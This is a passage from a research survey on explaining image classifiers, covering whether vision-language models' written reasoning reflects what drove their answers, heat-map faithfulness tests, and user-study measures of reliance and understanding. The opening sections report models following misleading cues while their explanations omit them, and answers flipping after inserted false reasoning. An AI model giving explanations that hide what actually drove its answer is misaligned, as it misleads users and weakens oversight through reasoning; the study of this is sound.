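With the hint added, the explanations disclosed more but were still incomplete, and the answers were worse. For 35 of the 49 wrong answers, the explanation mentioned only the text, although the marks alone had misled the model in 44 of those 49 scenes.

Newer commercial models vary a great deal by task. On questions about art style and visual similarity, OpenAI's gpt-6-luna followed the misleading cues in 19 of 22 cases and never mentioned them. On recoloured photographs, it followed them in none of 48 cases. Claude Haiku 5.5 followed them in 19 of 21 cases on the style and similarity questions, and mentioned them in 15 of those 19.

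When a cue changes a model's answer but the explanation doesn't mention it, the omission shows unfaithfulness about as clearly as these methods can. But the test only covers cues the researchers thought of. The walker's classifier might pass a test for open water and still rely on the photographer's watermark without mentioning it.

### Changing the written reasoning

If a model writes its reasons before its answer, researchers can also test it by altering the reasons and checking whether the answer changes accordingly. This does not work for systems like those of Hendricks and Kayser, which choose the label before generating the explanation.

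In *Seeing Is Not Checking*, Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026) inserted one false sentence at the start of a model's reasoning and let the model continue from there. In their example, Kimi-VL-A3B correctly identified a cap in a photograph as black. When its reasoning began with a false sentence about the cap's colour, it answered "red", even though it still had access to the photograph.

The researchers tested ten open models on 3,000 questions about everyday photographs, charts and mathematics problems shown as images. They counted only questions that a model answered correctly both on its own and after a true sentence. On the photographs, 94% of answers stayed correct after a sentence with no factual content. After a false sentence, only 50% were correct, and 46% matched the answer that the false sentence implied. Uncertainty about the picture doesn't explain this, because accuracy after a false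 sentence was no better on questions that a model had answered with more than 99% confidence. When the researchers replaced the photograph with a written description, that accuracy rose to 86%. With the photographs, it ranged from 16% for ERNIE-4.5-VL to 84% for Gemma-4-26B.

This is partial evidence of faithfulness, because the written reasons affected the answer, which a sentence written afterwards cannot do. But to explain an image classification, the words must follow from the picture and the label must follow from the words. Here the second condition held, but the first often failed. A user who read the reasoning about the red cap would learn how the answer followed from the text but would be misled about what the model got from the photograph. Lyu and colleagues inserted the false sentences into the reasoning, so the figures don't measure how often models make such mistakes unprompted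 or how they treat mistakes of their own.

A model's written reasoning can include a claim that had no effect on its answer. In a labelled sample of cases where the model recovered from a false sentence in its reasoning, more than half the time it used the true fact without ever commenting on the false sentence. Nothing in the text showed readers that they should ignore that sentence.

Images used in a model's reasoning can also have little effect on its answer. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) studied two models that zoom in on parts of an image while they reason. Replacing the enlarged details with the wrong parts of the image barely changed the models' accuracy, whereas inserting errors into the text changed it significantly. A user would naturally assume that the answer was based on the enlarged details.

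When altered reasoning does change the answer, the cause may be an answer revealed in the reasoning rather than the reasons themselves. Rahimiakbar and colleagues took 50 recoloured photographs with misleading cues and replaced Qwen2.5-VL-7B's reasoning with the reasoning it had written when there were no cues. This raised the number of correct answers from 3 to 30. Supplying only the model's earlier answer produced 38 correct answers, while supplying the reasoning with the answer edited out produced 1. Most of the benefit could therefore have come from the revealed answer, although the edited text was fairly generic and more informative reasons might have done better.

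An answer that stays the same when the reasoning is altered is also hard to interpret. Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*, tracked the confidence of 18 models as they reasoned and found that the models tended to reinforce an early choice. *Journey Before Destination* points out that a model can also get from the picture to the answer without using the reasoning text, for example through associations it learned in training. Balasubramanian and colleagues add that the model would not have produced the altered reasoning itself, so its reaction to that text may be weak evidence of how it normally behaves.

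### Heat maps can be unfaithful too

One reply is that alternatives such as heat maps have the same problem. In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues proposed two "sanity checks" for heat maps, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes. One replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers, and the other trains the network on shuffled labels. A map that reflects what the network has learned should change substantially in both cases. Two well-known methods, guided backpropagation and deconvolution, failed the check with random weights. Their maps could still look convincing. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) makes the comparison with an edge detector, which would neatly outline the grebe without any connection to the network's decision.

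Passing these checks is necessary but doesn't prove that a map is faithful. According to *Playing the network backward* (2026), the checks are also flawed because outlines from the picture survive in the maps from before and after randomisation, which can make the maps deceptively similar.

A more demanding test removes pixels from hottest to coolest and tracks the probability of the predicted label. If the map is faithful, the probability should drop sharply early on. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) applied this test to Grad-CAM on a classifier of hand signs. Averaged over the whole removal, the probability was 0.081 when the hottest pixels went first and 0.211 when the order was random. The maps also lost their focus on the hand when the researchers randomised the classifier's last layers, as faithful maps should.

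Beating a random order is a weak test, and a Grad-CAM map can pass it while still highlighting some areas that the network cannot use, as in the experiment with the blind strip. Removing pixels also produces pictures unlike any in the training data, so the probability may fall because the picture is damaged rather than because the evidence is gone. Hooker and colleagues therefore retrained the networks on the damaged pictures, and several heat-map methods then did about as well as random rankings. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans, recounts this result and warns that the results of removal tests also depend on the size of the removed patches and what replaces them.

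A heat map that fits the prediction on one picture may still be unstable. Babadi and Karimipour (2026) showed in *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* that imperceptible changes to a picture can move the heat map for CLIP, an image-and-text model, to an irrelevant region without changing the prediction.

So a heat map isn't trustworthy merely because it comes from inside the network. *Attentive Explanations* (2016), an early system that produced both a sentence and a map of the image regions it attended to, classed the sentence as a justification and the map as introspection. The later tests show that a map needs evidence before it can be called introspection. Even so, the two forms aren't equal. Grad-CAM at least computes its map from the classifier's own values, which a sentence generator without access to the classifier can't do, and anyone with access to the classifier can test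 the map by removing pixels.

### Evidence for the label or an account of the classifier

The other reply is that the explanation doesn't need to state what the classifier used. Hendricks and colleagues openly called the output of their 2018 system "rationalizations". On this view, the walker wants to know whether the bird is a grebe. A red eye is evidence that it is, whether or not the network used it, and the walker can check the photograph for one.

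This argument is good but limited. A field guide contains no information about the classifier either, and it still helps people identify birds. But an explanation used this way has to meet the standards for evidence, so its claims must be true of the photograph and must favour this label over the likely alternatives. He and colleagues propose scoring explanations on roughly these two qualities, neither of which concerns what the classifier actually used.

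Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues measured something similar with four multimodal models. They gave a separate model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, each picture, the possible labels and the explanation, and it rated the explanation from 1 to 5 on nine qualities. Explanations in plain sentences averaged 4.46 for making only claims that the picture supports, and bare lists of features averaged 4.81. The sentences averaged 3.69 for naming features that distinguish the chosen label from the others, and the lists averaged 3.62. Some explanations were wrong even though the label was right, for instance when a model identified a flower correctly but miscounted its petals.

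Explanations were rated higher for separating the labels when the label was correct (a rank correlation of 0.30 to 0.35 for sentences, lists and simple rules). This somewhat supports the view that sentences can serve as evidence. But the correlation is modest, and the judge may have inflated it by recognising the flower and marking down explanations for wrong labels, which a user who doesn't recognise the flower couldn't do.

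The generator also produces a justification for whatever label it receives, as it did for the swallow labelled a Painted Bunting, so the existence of a justification is little evidence that the label is correct.

How strongly a true explanation supports the label depends on the features it cites. Suppose, for illustration, that the classifier is right 80% of the time, so the odds that the walker's label is right are 4 to 1. Suppose also that the generator finds two true supporting features for 90% of right labels and 80% of wrong ones. Learning only that the sentence is true multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.8, which gives 4.5 to 1, or 82%. Suppose instead that the walker checks for a particular feature found in 95% of Western Grebes but only 5% of the birds the classifier confuses with them. Finding it multiplies the original odds by 19, which gives 76 to 1, or nearly 99%.

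Almost all of the benefit in the second case comes from knowing how common red eyes are among similar birds. The explanation helps by directing the walker's attention to the eye, but it doesn't include those percentages, and a field guide could have given the same hint. The generator also selects features that fit the label, so a walker who checks only those will miss the ones that count against it.

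Evidence that supports the label can even mislead users about how the classifier works. If the network relies on the open water, a true sentence about the red eye can help the walker confirm that this bird is a grebe. But it may also suggest that the classifier can recognise red eyes, which would make its label for the next bird seem better founded than it is.

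## How is interpretability measured from the user's side?

Researchers can test whether an explanation is faithful without involving users, but they need people to find out whether it helps. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (Stefanowski, 2026) cites a review in which 97% of the papers stated that explanations serve users, though most of them included no user study.

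Studies that involve people measure different things. Participants may rate an explanation, predict the classifier's answer, or decide whether to accept its advice. The same explanation can do well on one measure and badly on another.

### Ratings of satisfaction, clarity and trust

The simplest procedure is to show people an explanation and ask how strongly they agree with a statement about it, usually on a scale from 1 to 5. The explanation's score is the average answer.

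*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) reports a study of this kind with 65 graduate students who had at least a year's experience in computer vision. The study compared three versions of an image classifier. One was an ordinary network, one was trained on pictures altered to mislead it (adversarial training), and one had the same adversarial training plus a filter that smooths its early feature maps. Each student saw heat maps from all three versions for 20 small pictures of clothes, animals and vehicles, in random order and without knowing which version produced each map. The students rated whether each map gave enough information to understand the decision, and whether it made them trust the classification. At the end, they chose the most comprehensible of three maps shown side by side.

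| Version | Enough information | Trust | Chosen as most comprehensible | Accuracy on clothes | Accuracy on animals and vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.08 | 2.02 | 15% | 89.9% | 90.9% |
| Adversarial training | 2.99 | 3.08 | 27% | 79.9% | 80.5% |
| Adversarial training and smoothing | 3.33 | 3.14 | 58% | 80.3% | 80.8% |

These results are good evidence that people with this background find the smoothed maps clearer. They don't show that the students understood the classifier better, because nobody had to predict an answer or find a mistake. Some students praised the smoothed maps for matching the object, which is a judgement of plausibility. A map that correctly showed a classifier relying on the image background would probably have done badly.

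The trust ratings are even harder to interpret. The students trusted the ordinary network least, although it was about ten percentage points more accurate than the other two on normal pictures. The other two did much better on pictures altered to mislead them, which is a reason to trust them, but the heat maps didn't show this. More trust is an improvement only if the classifier deserves it, and trust ratings don't measure whether it does.

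Preferences can also reflect what people already believe. In a survey that Stefanowski describes, 148 people looked at heat maps for photographs of ten familiar animals and picked up to two favourites for each photograph. The maps came from three methods applied to a ResNet, a common type of image network. ProtoPNet, which compares parts of a photograph with parts of training photographs, scored 1,045 points, while the other two methods scored 763 and 643. Respondents had also said which body parts they considered important for recognising each animal, and some of these answers correlated strongly with their choices. For example, ProtoPNet's score correlated with the expectation of stripes on tigers and zebras. This would be expected if people prefer maps that highlight the features they would use themselves, whether or not the network uses them.

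Drawing style can also affect ratings. In a pilot for the survey, the three methods' different graphics confused people, so the final version used one format for all three. Stefanowski recommends such pilots, and extra questions that help check the answers, over simple satisfaction questionnaires.

Even people's ratings of their own behaviour predict that behaviour only moderately. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, participants' self-rated reliance on the system had a correlation of 0.425 with how often they followed its advice, so the ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation between people. The figure for how often they used the explanations was about 7%.

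Ratings are the right way to find out what users like, which matters because people may not read an explanation they find unpleasant or confusing. But ratings can't replace a test of what users understand or decide.

### Predicting the classifier's answers

A simulatability test measures users' understanding of a classifier by how well they can predict its answers. For example, a user who understands a bird classifier should be able to predict its answer for a new photograph, including when that answer will be wrong.

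Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, turned this idea into a score and tested it on heat maps with 1,150 online participants. Each participant studied five pictures together with the classifier's predictions, then predicted its answers for seven new pictures. This happened three times, so participants had seen 5, 10 and finally 15 examples. One group studied the examples with explanations and another without. The utility score after *K* examples is the ratio of their success rates:

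$$\text{Utility-}K = \frac{P\big(\psi^{(K)}(x) = f(x)\big)}{P\big(\psi^{(0)}(x) = f(x)\big)}$$

Here $f(x)$ is the classifier's answer for picture *x*, $\psi^{(K)}$ is a person who studied *K* examples with explanations, and $\psi^{(0)}$ is a person who studied the same examples without them. If the first group predicts 75% of the answers and the second 60%, the score is 1.25. A score of 1 means that the explanations made no difference. The overall score is the area under the curve of these ratios as *K* grows, which is roughly their average. (Heat maps raised it in two of the three tasks.)

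The formula does not use the true label, so a participant who expects the classifier to mistake a husky for a wolf scores a point if it does.

Participants see no explanations during the test. This matters most for explanations in words. Anyone who reads "this is a Western Grebe because it has a red eye" can name the classifier's answer without learning anything about the classifier. Such explanations would get near-perfect scores in a simulatability study that showed them during the test.

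Prior knowledge can also inflate the score. If a classifier is nearly always right, people can predict its answers by identifying the animal themselves. In the two tasks where this was a risk, Colin and colleagues chose the pictures so that half of the classifier's predictions were wrong.

The score is a ratio, so it doesn't show the starting point. An improvement from 50% to 60% and one from 80% to 96% both give 1.2. The tasks also had only two possible labels, whereas a bird classifier may have hundreds. A person can also predict a classifier's output well without being able to correct it. The walker may learn that the app calls every pale-necked bird on open water a Western Grebe, but still not know which species is in the photograph.

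### Accuracy of the person and the classifier together

For someone who has to make a decision, the obvious measure is how often the decision is right. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, set a demanding standard for it:

$$P_{H\&AI} > \max(P_H,\, P_{AI})$$

A person advised by the AI has to be more accurate than either the person or the AI alone. Otherwise, leaving the decision to one of them would be at least as accurate.

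Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, provide an example in which advice helped but fell short of this standard. Ten clinicians estimated the age of a fetus from an ultrasound image of its head. Their advice came from a version of ProtoPNet that sorts such images into 13 age ranges. Alone, the clinicians were wrong by 23.5 days on average. With the network's predictions the error fell to 15.7 days, and with predictions and explanations it was 14.3 days. The network's own error was 9.4 days, so on average the clinicians would have done better to copy it. (Clinicians normally measure the head instead of judging its age by eye, so none of them was an expert at this task.)

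Accuracy is easy to interpret when all mistakes are equally bad, but it doesn't show which mistakes an explanation prevented or caused.

### Switching and holding firm

Researchers measure reliance by what people do with the advice. The agreement fraction is the share of final decisions that match the advice. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person then adopted the advice. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, eight used the agreement fraction and eight used the switch fraction. Neither measure accounts for whether the advice was right, so a rise in either could be good or bad.

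Schemmer and colleagues therefore separate right advice from wrong advice. Their participants first decide alone, then see the advice, and then make a final decision. Two ratios describe the result:

$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{cases first wrong, advice right, finally right}}{\text{cases first wrong, advice right}}$$

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{cases first right, advice wrong, finally right}}{\text{cases first right, advice wrong}}$$

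Relative AI reliance (RAIR) measures how often people who start with a wrong answer accept the classifier's correct one. Relative self-reliance (RSR) measures how often people keep a right answer when the classifier contradicts it. Both range from 0 to 1, and a perfect user would score 1 on each.

Suppose a group of bird-watchers labels photographs, then sees a classifier's answers and can change their own. In 30 photographs, they are wrong at first and the classifier is right, and they switch to the right answer in 21. In another 20, they are right at first and the classifier is wrong, and they keep their answer in 12. The researchers then add an explanation to the classifier's advice.

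| | Advice only | Advice and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted right advice (of 30) | 21 | 24 |
| RAIR | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Rejected wrong advice (of 20) | 12 | 9 |
| RSR | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Right decisions (of 50) | 33 | 33 |
| Gave up a right answer for wrong advice | 8 | 11 |

The explanation made the bird-watchers more willing to follow the classifier, whether it was right or wrong. Under-reliance fell from nine cases to six and over-reliance rose from eight to eleven, so accuracy stayed at 66%. Reporting only accuracy would hide this change. The change may not matter for a birding list. In a clinic, three more cases in which a doctor abandons a correct diagnosis may be much worse or much better than three in which a doctor misses a correction, depending on the disease.

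Experiments have found shifts of this kind in both directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), example-based explanations led to a higher RAIR than feature-based ones, but also a lower RSR than no explanation. In the image classification experiment in *Follow Me, Everything Is Alright (or Not)*, with 126 participants, explanations shown with confidence scores had the opposite effect, as people rejected wrong advice more often but also accepted right advice less often.

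Schemmer and colleagues report a more favourable result, though their task used text instead of images. About 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, and half of them saw the words that had influenced the AI highlighted. The highlighting raised RAIR from 29.6% to 38.9%. RSR fell from 71.9% to 69.5%, a drop small enough to be due to chance. The researchers conclude that people did not simply follow the AI more often, since RSR would then have fallen significantly. This is plausible, but a study of this size could easily miss a modest fall.

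Separating cases of right and wrong advice changes the interpretation of one result on verbal explanations. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), which studies advice based on more than one type of data, adding explanatory sentences raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice in 37.7% of cases with sentences and 40.0% without, a difference well within chance, so the sentences did not measurably help people tell right advice from wrong.

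Schemmer and colleagues exclude cases from the two ratios when the person's first decision and the advice agree, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the classifier or on their own judgement. But when both are wrong, the advice can still do harm, because it may discourage the person from looking again. With 200 bird species, a user can also switch from one wrong answer to another, and neither ratio counts this.

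The ratios also do not test whether an explanation is faithful. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) applied them to explanations written by ChatGPT, which was prompted to say in under 50 words why a review was genuine or deceptive. A different model gave the advice. Such explanations could still improve both ratios if they pointed people to useful evidence.

### When the answer is a number

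An estimate of age is rarely exactly right or wrong, so Nicolson and colleagues used a measure called the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{revised estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{model's estimate} - \text{first estimate}}$$

A clinician who first estimates 140 days, learns that the model estimates 150 and moves to 146 has a weight of advice of 6/10, or 0.6. A value of 0 means the clinician kept the first estimate, and a value of 1 means they fully adopted the model's. The measure becomes unstable when the first estimate is close to the model's, because the difference between them is the denominator and is then almost zero, so the researchers left out such cases.

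The weight of advice measures how much the model influences clinicians, but not whether that influence is appropriate. To judge appropriateness, Nicolson and colleagues compared the model's error with the error in the clinician's first estimate. If the model was closer to the truth, moving towards it counted as appropriate reliance, and not moving towards it counted as under-reliance. If the model was no closer, moving towards it counted as over-reliance. Clinicians behaved appropriately in 65.8% of cases with predictions alone and 69.2% with explanations, a difference that could be due to chance.

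This definition avoids an arbitrary cutoff for what counts as a correct estimate. But it doesn't measure how far people change their estimates or whether they end up closer to the truth. A clinician who shifts an estimate by one day when the model's is thirty days more accurate gets full credit.

### Confidence, time and later skill

An explanation might leave the walker's decisions unchanged and still help by making clear which of them are doubtful. To measure this, researchers can ask for a confidence level with each decision and compare it with the results. If participants give percentages, one common score groups the decisions by stated confidence and averages the gaps:

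$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\big|$$

Here *N* is the number of decisions and $n_b$ the number in group *b*. Suppose a birder gives 100 answers. She is 90% sure of 40 of them and gets 70% of those right, and she is 60% sure of the other 60 and gets 60% of those right. The error is 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.08. A low error does not by itself make the answers useful. Someone who tosses a coin between two species and always claims to be 50% sure is perfectly calibrated, but their answers give no information about which species it is.

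Many studies ask for confidence on a scale of 1 to 5 or 1 to 7, which doesn't translate into percentages. These studies can only test whether people are more confident when they are right. We can learn little from an increase in average confidence. In the ultrasound study, it rose from 3.18 without advice to 3.33 with predictions and 3.39 with explanations, but adding explanations to the predictions did not significantly improve accuracy. Nicolson and colleagues suggest that some clinicians may have felt more confident because they were doing the task for the third time.

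Decision time is easy to record but hard to interpret. A user who takes longer may be checking a detail in the explanation, such as a red eye, against the photograph, or may be struggling to understand the sentence. A user who decides quickly may have found the explanation clear or may have accepted the label without reading the explanation. The clinicians took 17.2 seconds per image with predictions and 19.6 seconds with explanations, but the difference was not significant. Decision time is most useful alongside a measure of accuracy or reliance, because if two explanations lead to equally good decisions, the one that lets users decide faster is better.

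Some users will also have to classify images without the classifier, for instance when their phone has no signal. To test what they have learned, researchers can compare their accuracy on new pictures before and after a period with the classifier, giving no advice in either test. To isolate the effect of the explanations, researchers have to subtract the improvement of people who received advice alone. If accuracy rises from 50% to 65% among birders who received explanations, and from 50% to 60% among those who received advice alone, the explanations account for five percentage points. The difference can be negative if the explanations encourage people to stop looking for themselves.

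Participants work without explanations in both the learning test and the test by Colin and colleagues, but they identify the bird in the former and predict the classifier's answer in the latter. A person trained by a classifier that relies on open water could predict its answers very well but identify birds badly. Raees and Papangelis found that studies of reliance rarely measure the loss of skills, and that most record isolated interactions rather than changes over time.

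### Choices that can change the result

The two ratios of Schemmer and colleagues require users to make a first decision without advice, and 20 of the 22 studies in the review by Raees and Papangelis collected one. But the Merlin app doesn't ask its users to choose a species before it answers. Writing down an answer may make people think harder or make them reluctant to change their minds, so reliance in such an experiment may differ from reliance in ordinary use.

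A study can have each participant try every condition or only one. If each participant tries every condition, differences between people largely cancel out. These differences can be large. In the ultrasound study, one clinician agreed with the model's predictions 29% of the time, and two others always agreed. But participants also learn as they go. Nicolson and colleagues always showed the predictions first and added the explanations at least a day later, so practice could account for some of the change. Colin and colleagues gave each participant only one condition, which removes this problem but requires more people.

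Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, combined the two approaches in a bird identification study with 136 participants. Each person saw either sentences or example images, but everyone saw both correct and incorrect explanations. This suited their aim of measuring how much incorrect explanations mislead people. They proposed a score for this called Deception of Reliance.

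**How often the AI is right.** Schemmer and colleagues had an AI with an accuracy of 86%, but selected the reviews so that its advice was right only half the time. This gives researchers enough errors to study, at the price of an unrealistic mixture. The worked example shows how much the mixture matters. If *p* is the share of these disagreements in which the classifier is right, accuracy in them is

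$$p \times \text{RAIR} + (1 - p) \times \text{RSR}$$

In the example, *p* was 0.6 and the explanation did not change accuracy. With the same two ratios, the explanation would raise accuracy from 69% to 76.5% if *p* were 0.9, and lower it from 64% to 59% if *p* were 0.4. The explanation could therefore look helpful, useless or harmful depending on *p*, even if people responded to it in the same way. In practice, people may become more cautious when they notice many errors, which could change the ratios.

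A study that compares unaided people with people who receive both advice and an explanation can't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the advice. In the ultrasound study, the clinicians' error fell by 9.2 days from the first stage to the last, but 7.8 days of that drop had already occurred by the middle stage, when they had seen predictions without explanations.

People shown an explanation might do better than a control group shown only the advice because any addition to the screen could make them pay more attention. Colin and colleagues therefore gave another group heat maps that marked eye-catching areas of the picture and had nothing to do with the classifier. These maps scored 0.95, 1.02 and 0.94 on the three tasks, so extra attention is unlikely to explain the gains from real heat maps. For explanations in words, a comparable control would be a fluent sentence about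 the picture that gives no reason for the label.

Stefanowski describes a widely used classification by Doshi-Velez and Kim with three levels of evaluation. In the first, experts do their real task. In the second, participants, usually lay people, do a simplified task. The third uses computed scores and no people. Of the 22 studies in the review, 20 used lay people or crowd workers, and seven used a simulated AI.

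Crowd workers make large studies affordable, and for a bird app they may resemble the actual users. They are a poor substitute for radiologists, who know what a correct explanation should mention and face more serious consequences from a wrong decision. Even a large study of people who have never read an X-ray can't show how radiologists would respond to a sentence about one. Half of the studies acknowledge that their participants or tasks limit what they can conclude.

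## Which explanations help users predict a classifier's output or catch its errors?

A heat map can teach people how a classifier behaves if the highlighted area, such as the snow behind a wolf, reveals the classifier's rule. It helps much less when a classifier confuses two animals that look alike. Tests of concept-based explanations have given conflicting results, and the evidence on explanations written as sentences is mostly indirect.

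### Will the network find the cat?

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, gave 64 people with a technical background 14 photographs each. For half of the photographs, they predicted whether a classifier would report a cat, and for the other half, whether it would report a horse. The classifier was VGG16, retrained on 20 kinds of object. Each photograph came with 12 similar pictures from the training set and the classifier's results for them. Half of the participants also saw heat maps for these 12 pictures. Nobody saw a heat map for the photograph they were judging, so the maps couldn't reveal the answer.

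People with maps predicted 60.7% of the results correctly, compared with 55.1% for people without them. The difference is barely statistically significant (p = 0.045) and amounts to less than one more correct prediction per 14 photographs. Showing the classifier's numerical scores made no significant difference. Both groups did worse than someone who answered "yes" every time, who would have got 71% because the classifier reported the animal in ten of the 14 photographs, four times wrongly. Participants couldn't know this.

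Participants had the most trouble predicting the classifier's mistakes. Across all groups, they predicted 79.4% of the correct detections, 46.9% of the false alarms and 36.7% of the missed animals. They expected the classifier to be right in about two thirds of cases, but it was right in only 43%.

The maps did change what people paid attention to. When asked which features the classifier was sensitive to, people with maps mostly named things a map can highlight, such as legs, tails and outlines. These made up 83.9% of the features they mentioned, against 54.6% for people without maps, who more often named the background or the colours. Alqaraawi and colleagues suggest that this helped so little with prediction because a map that highlights a horse's legs doesn't show how far the score would drop if a fence hid them. They add that when the classifier misses a horse, the map is almost blank,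 because there is little evidence to highlight.

### When the place gives the rule away

Colin and colleagues compared six heat-map methods on three tasks, with about 240 people per task and 30 per condition. In the first task, the classifier distinguished huskies from wolves by whether the background was snow or grass. In the second, it sorted leaves into two plant families that people can't tell apart by shape. In the third, a standard network often confused kit foxes with red foxes. The table gives the share of the classifier's answers that people predicted correctly after studying 15 examples. SmoothGrad averages the heat maps from many noisy copies of a picture.

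| Task | No explanation | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 62.9% | 84.1% | 78.0% |
| Two families of leaves | 78.6% | 82.4% | 86.3% |
| Kit fox or red fox | 58.8% | 54.1% | 61.4% |

Over all three test rounds, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM both significantly improved predictions for the huskies and wolves. SmoothGrad also improved them for the leaves, but Grad-CAM did not. None of the six methods helped for the foxes.

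The researchers tested two possible explanations for the failure on foxes, and neither was supported. A pixel-removal test did not show that the maps were less faithful on foxes, and on the other two tasks some of the maps that scored best for faithfulness were among the least useful. The fox maps were also not unusually complicated, as measured by the size of each map as a compressed image file.

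A third measure fitted the results better. For each method, they took the regions that the maps highlighted in the two classes and had a program estimate how similar these regions would look to a person. The more similar they looked, the less the maps helped. If the maps highlight snow in one class and grass in the other, the user can easily see what to look for. If they highlight the ears of both foxes, the user still doesn't know whether the classifier responds to the ears' length, colour or angle.

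This account is plausible and fits the complaint of the Merlin user who asked why the highlighted part was important. But it is based on three tasks, which also differed in the network, the subject matter and the kind of mistake. Researchers would need to test many more pairs of classes to separate the effect of similar highlighted regions from everything else that makes the fox task hard.

A heat map could then show the walker that a classifier relies on open water, because the map would highlight the water around the bird.

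### Photographs that fool the network

People tend to assume that a classifier will label an image as they would. In *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images*, Folke, Li and colleagues (2021) tested whether explanations could correct this assumption. They used ordinary photographs and "natural adversarial" ones, which are unaltered and easy for people to recognize but which classifiers confidently mislabel. For example, the network ResNet-50 labeled an accordion as a breastplate.

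The 160 participants had to pick which of two labels the network had given a photograph. When the network was wrong, the other label was the true one. One group of 40 saw only the photograph. The other three groups, also of 40 each, saw the photograph with heat maps, with four example pictures (two for each label), or with both. The percentages below are the chances that a typical participant predicts the network's answer, converted from the coefficients of the researchers' statistical model.

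| Photograph | No explanation | Heat maps | Examples | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, network right | 97% | 95% | 88% | 88% |
| Ordinary, network wrong | 27% | 44% | 32% | 39% |
| Adversarial, network wrong | 26% | 49% | 35% | 47% |

Without explanations, people nearly always chose the true label, so they predicted only about a quarter of the network's mistakes. Heat maps almost doubled this share on the adversarial photographs. The examples also helped, but less. (The paper's text puts the benefit of heat maps at about four times that of examples, whereas its coefficients, 1.01 and 0.46, give a ratio of about two.)

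An explanation could also produce this result by making people generally suspicious. Suspicion can't fully explain the result for the heat maps, because people who saw them still recognised 95% of the correct answers. The researchers think the maps showed the network attending to strange parts of the picture. General suspicion is a more likely explanation for the effect of the examples, which lowered people's accuracy by nine percentage points on the photographs that the network got right.

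How much this matters depends on how often the network is wrong. For ordinary photographs and a network that is right 80% of the time, heat maps would raise the share of correct predictions from 83.3% to 84.5%, and examples would lower it to 77.1%. For a network that is right more than about 86% of the time, heat maps would also lower the share of correct predictions. Heat maps might still be worthwhile if missing an error is worse than raising a false alarm.

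Folke and colleagues also made the task easier than Alqaraawi and colleagues did. Their maps covered the photograph people had to judge, and a program chose examples that would give a simulated learner a more than 80% probability of reaching the network's answer. People may therefore have got the answer from the explanation without learning anything they could apply to the next photograph.

### Is the label right?

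A bird app shows its user the label, so the user doesn't need to predict it but does have to decide whether to believe it. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) tested this kind of decision in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, with 320 lay people and the network ResNet-34. Participants saw a photograph with the network's label and confidence, and answered yes or no to whether the label was correct. About half of them judged everyday objects and animals from ImageNet, and the others judged dog breeds. At least 30 people used each kind of explanation.

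Two of the heat-map methods, Grad-CAM and Extremal Perturbation, explained the network. Extremal Perturbation searches for the small set of pixels that best preserves the network's confidence. A third kind of map, used as a control, came from a program unconnected to the network that highlights the most eye-catching object in any picture. Another group saw the three training pictures of the predicted class that were most similar to the photograph.

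| Shown with label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map of eye-catching objects | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar pictures | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, people shown similar pictures did significantly better than those shown Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM did no better than the map that did not depend on the network, so people probably learned little about the network from it. Nguyen and colleagues observed that heat maps often highlight the main object whether the label is right or wrong. Similar pictures can show that a label is wrong. For example, when the network labeled a bee-eater as a lorikeet, the pictures of lorikeets had a blue and orange pattern that the bird in the photograph lacked.

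On dog breeds, people did significantly worse with either similar pictures or Extremal Perturbation heat maps than with the confidence score alone. They also did slightly worse with Grad-CAM heat maps, but that drop could be due to chance. So similar pictures can do harm, and these results don't show that all heat maps do.

Whether similar pictures help people catch a mistake depends on the type of mistake. A third of the photographs in the experiment were adversarial in another sense, in that the researchers had changed their pixels very slightly to make the network misclassify them. If the network mistakes one breed for a similar one, it retrieves pictures of dogs that a lay person can hardly distinguish from the dog in the photograph, which makes the wrong label more convincing. On unaltered photographs of dogs, weighted by how often each kind of case occurs, people shown similar pictures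 did best, at 82.9%. A simple rule that accepted every label above a certain confidence got 81.1%, and people shown heat maps or only confidence scores did worse than this rule.

Developers often score heat maps by whether they highlight the right object. Nguyen and colleagues compared three such scores with how well people did on the correctly labelled photographs. The highest correlation was 0.22, and most were close to zero.

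### Choosing between two classifiers

People who build classifiers might find heat maps more useful, since they know what the maps are meant to show. In *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) tested 43 people with experience in machine learning. In one task, participants compared two networks that were supposed to detect trains and buses. One had learned from wrongly labelled pictures and detected cars, vans and trucks instead. Participants studied 32 examples, then judged which network was more likely to be right about new pictures. In the other task, they predicted whether blurring part of a picture would change a network's answer.

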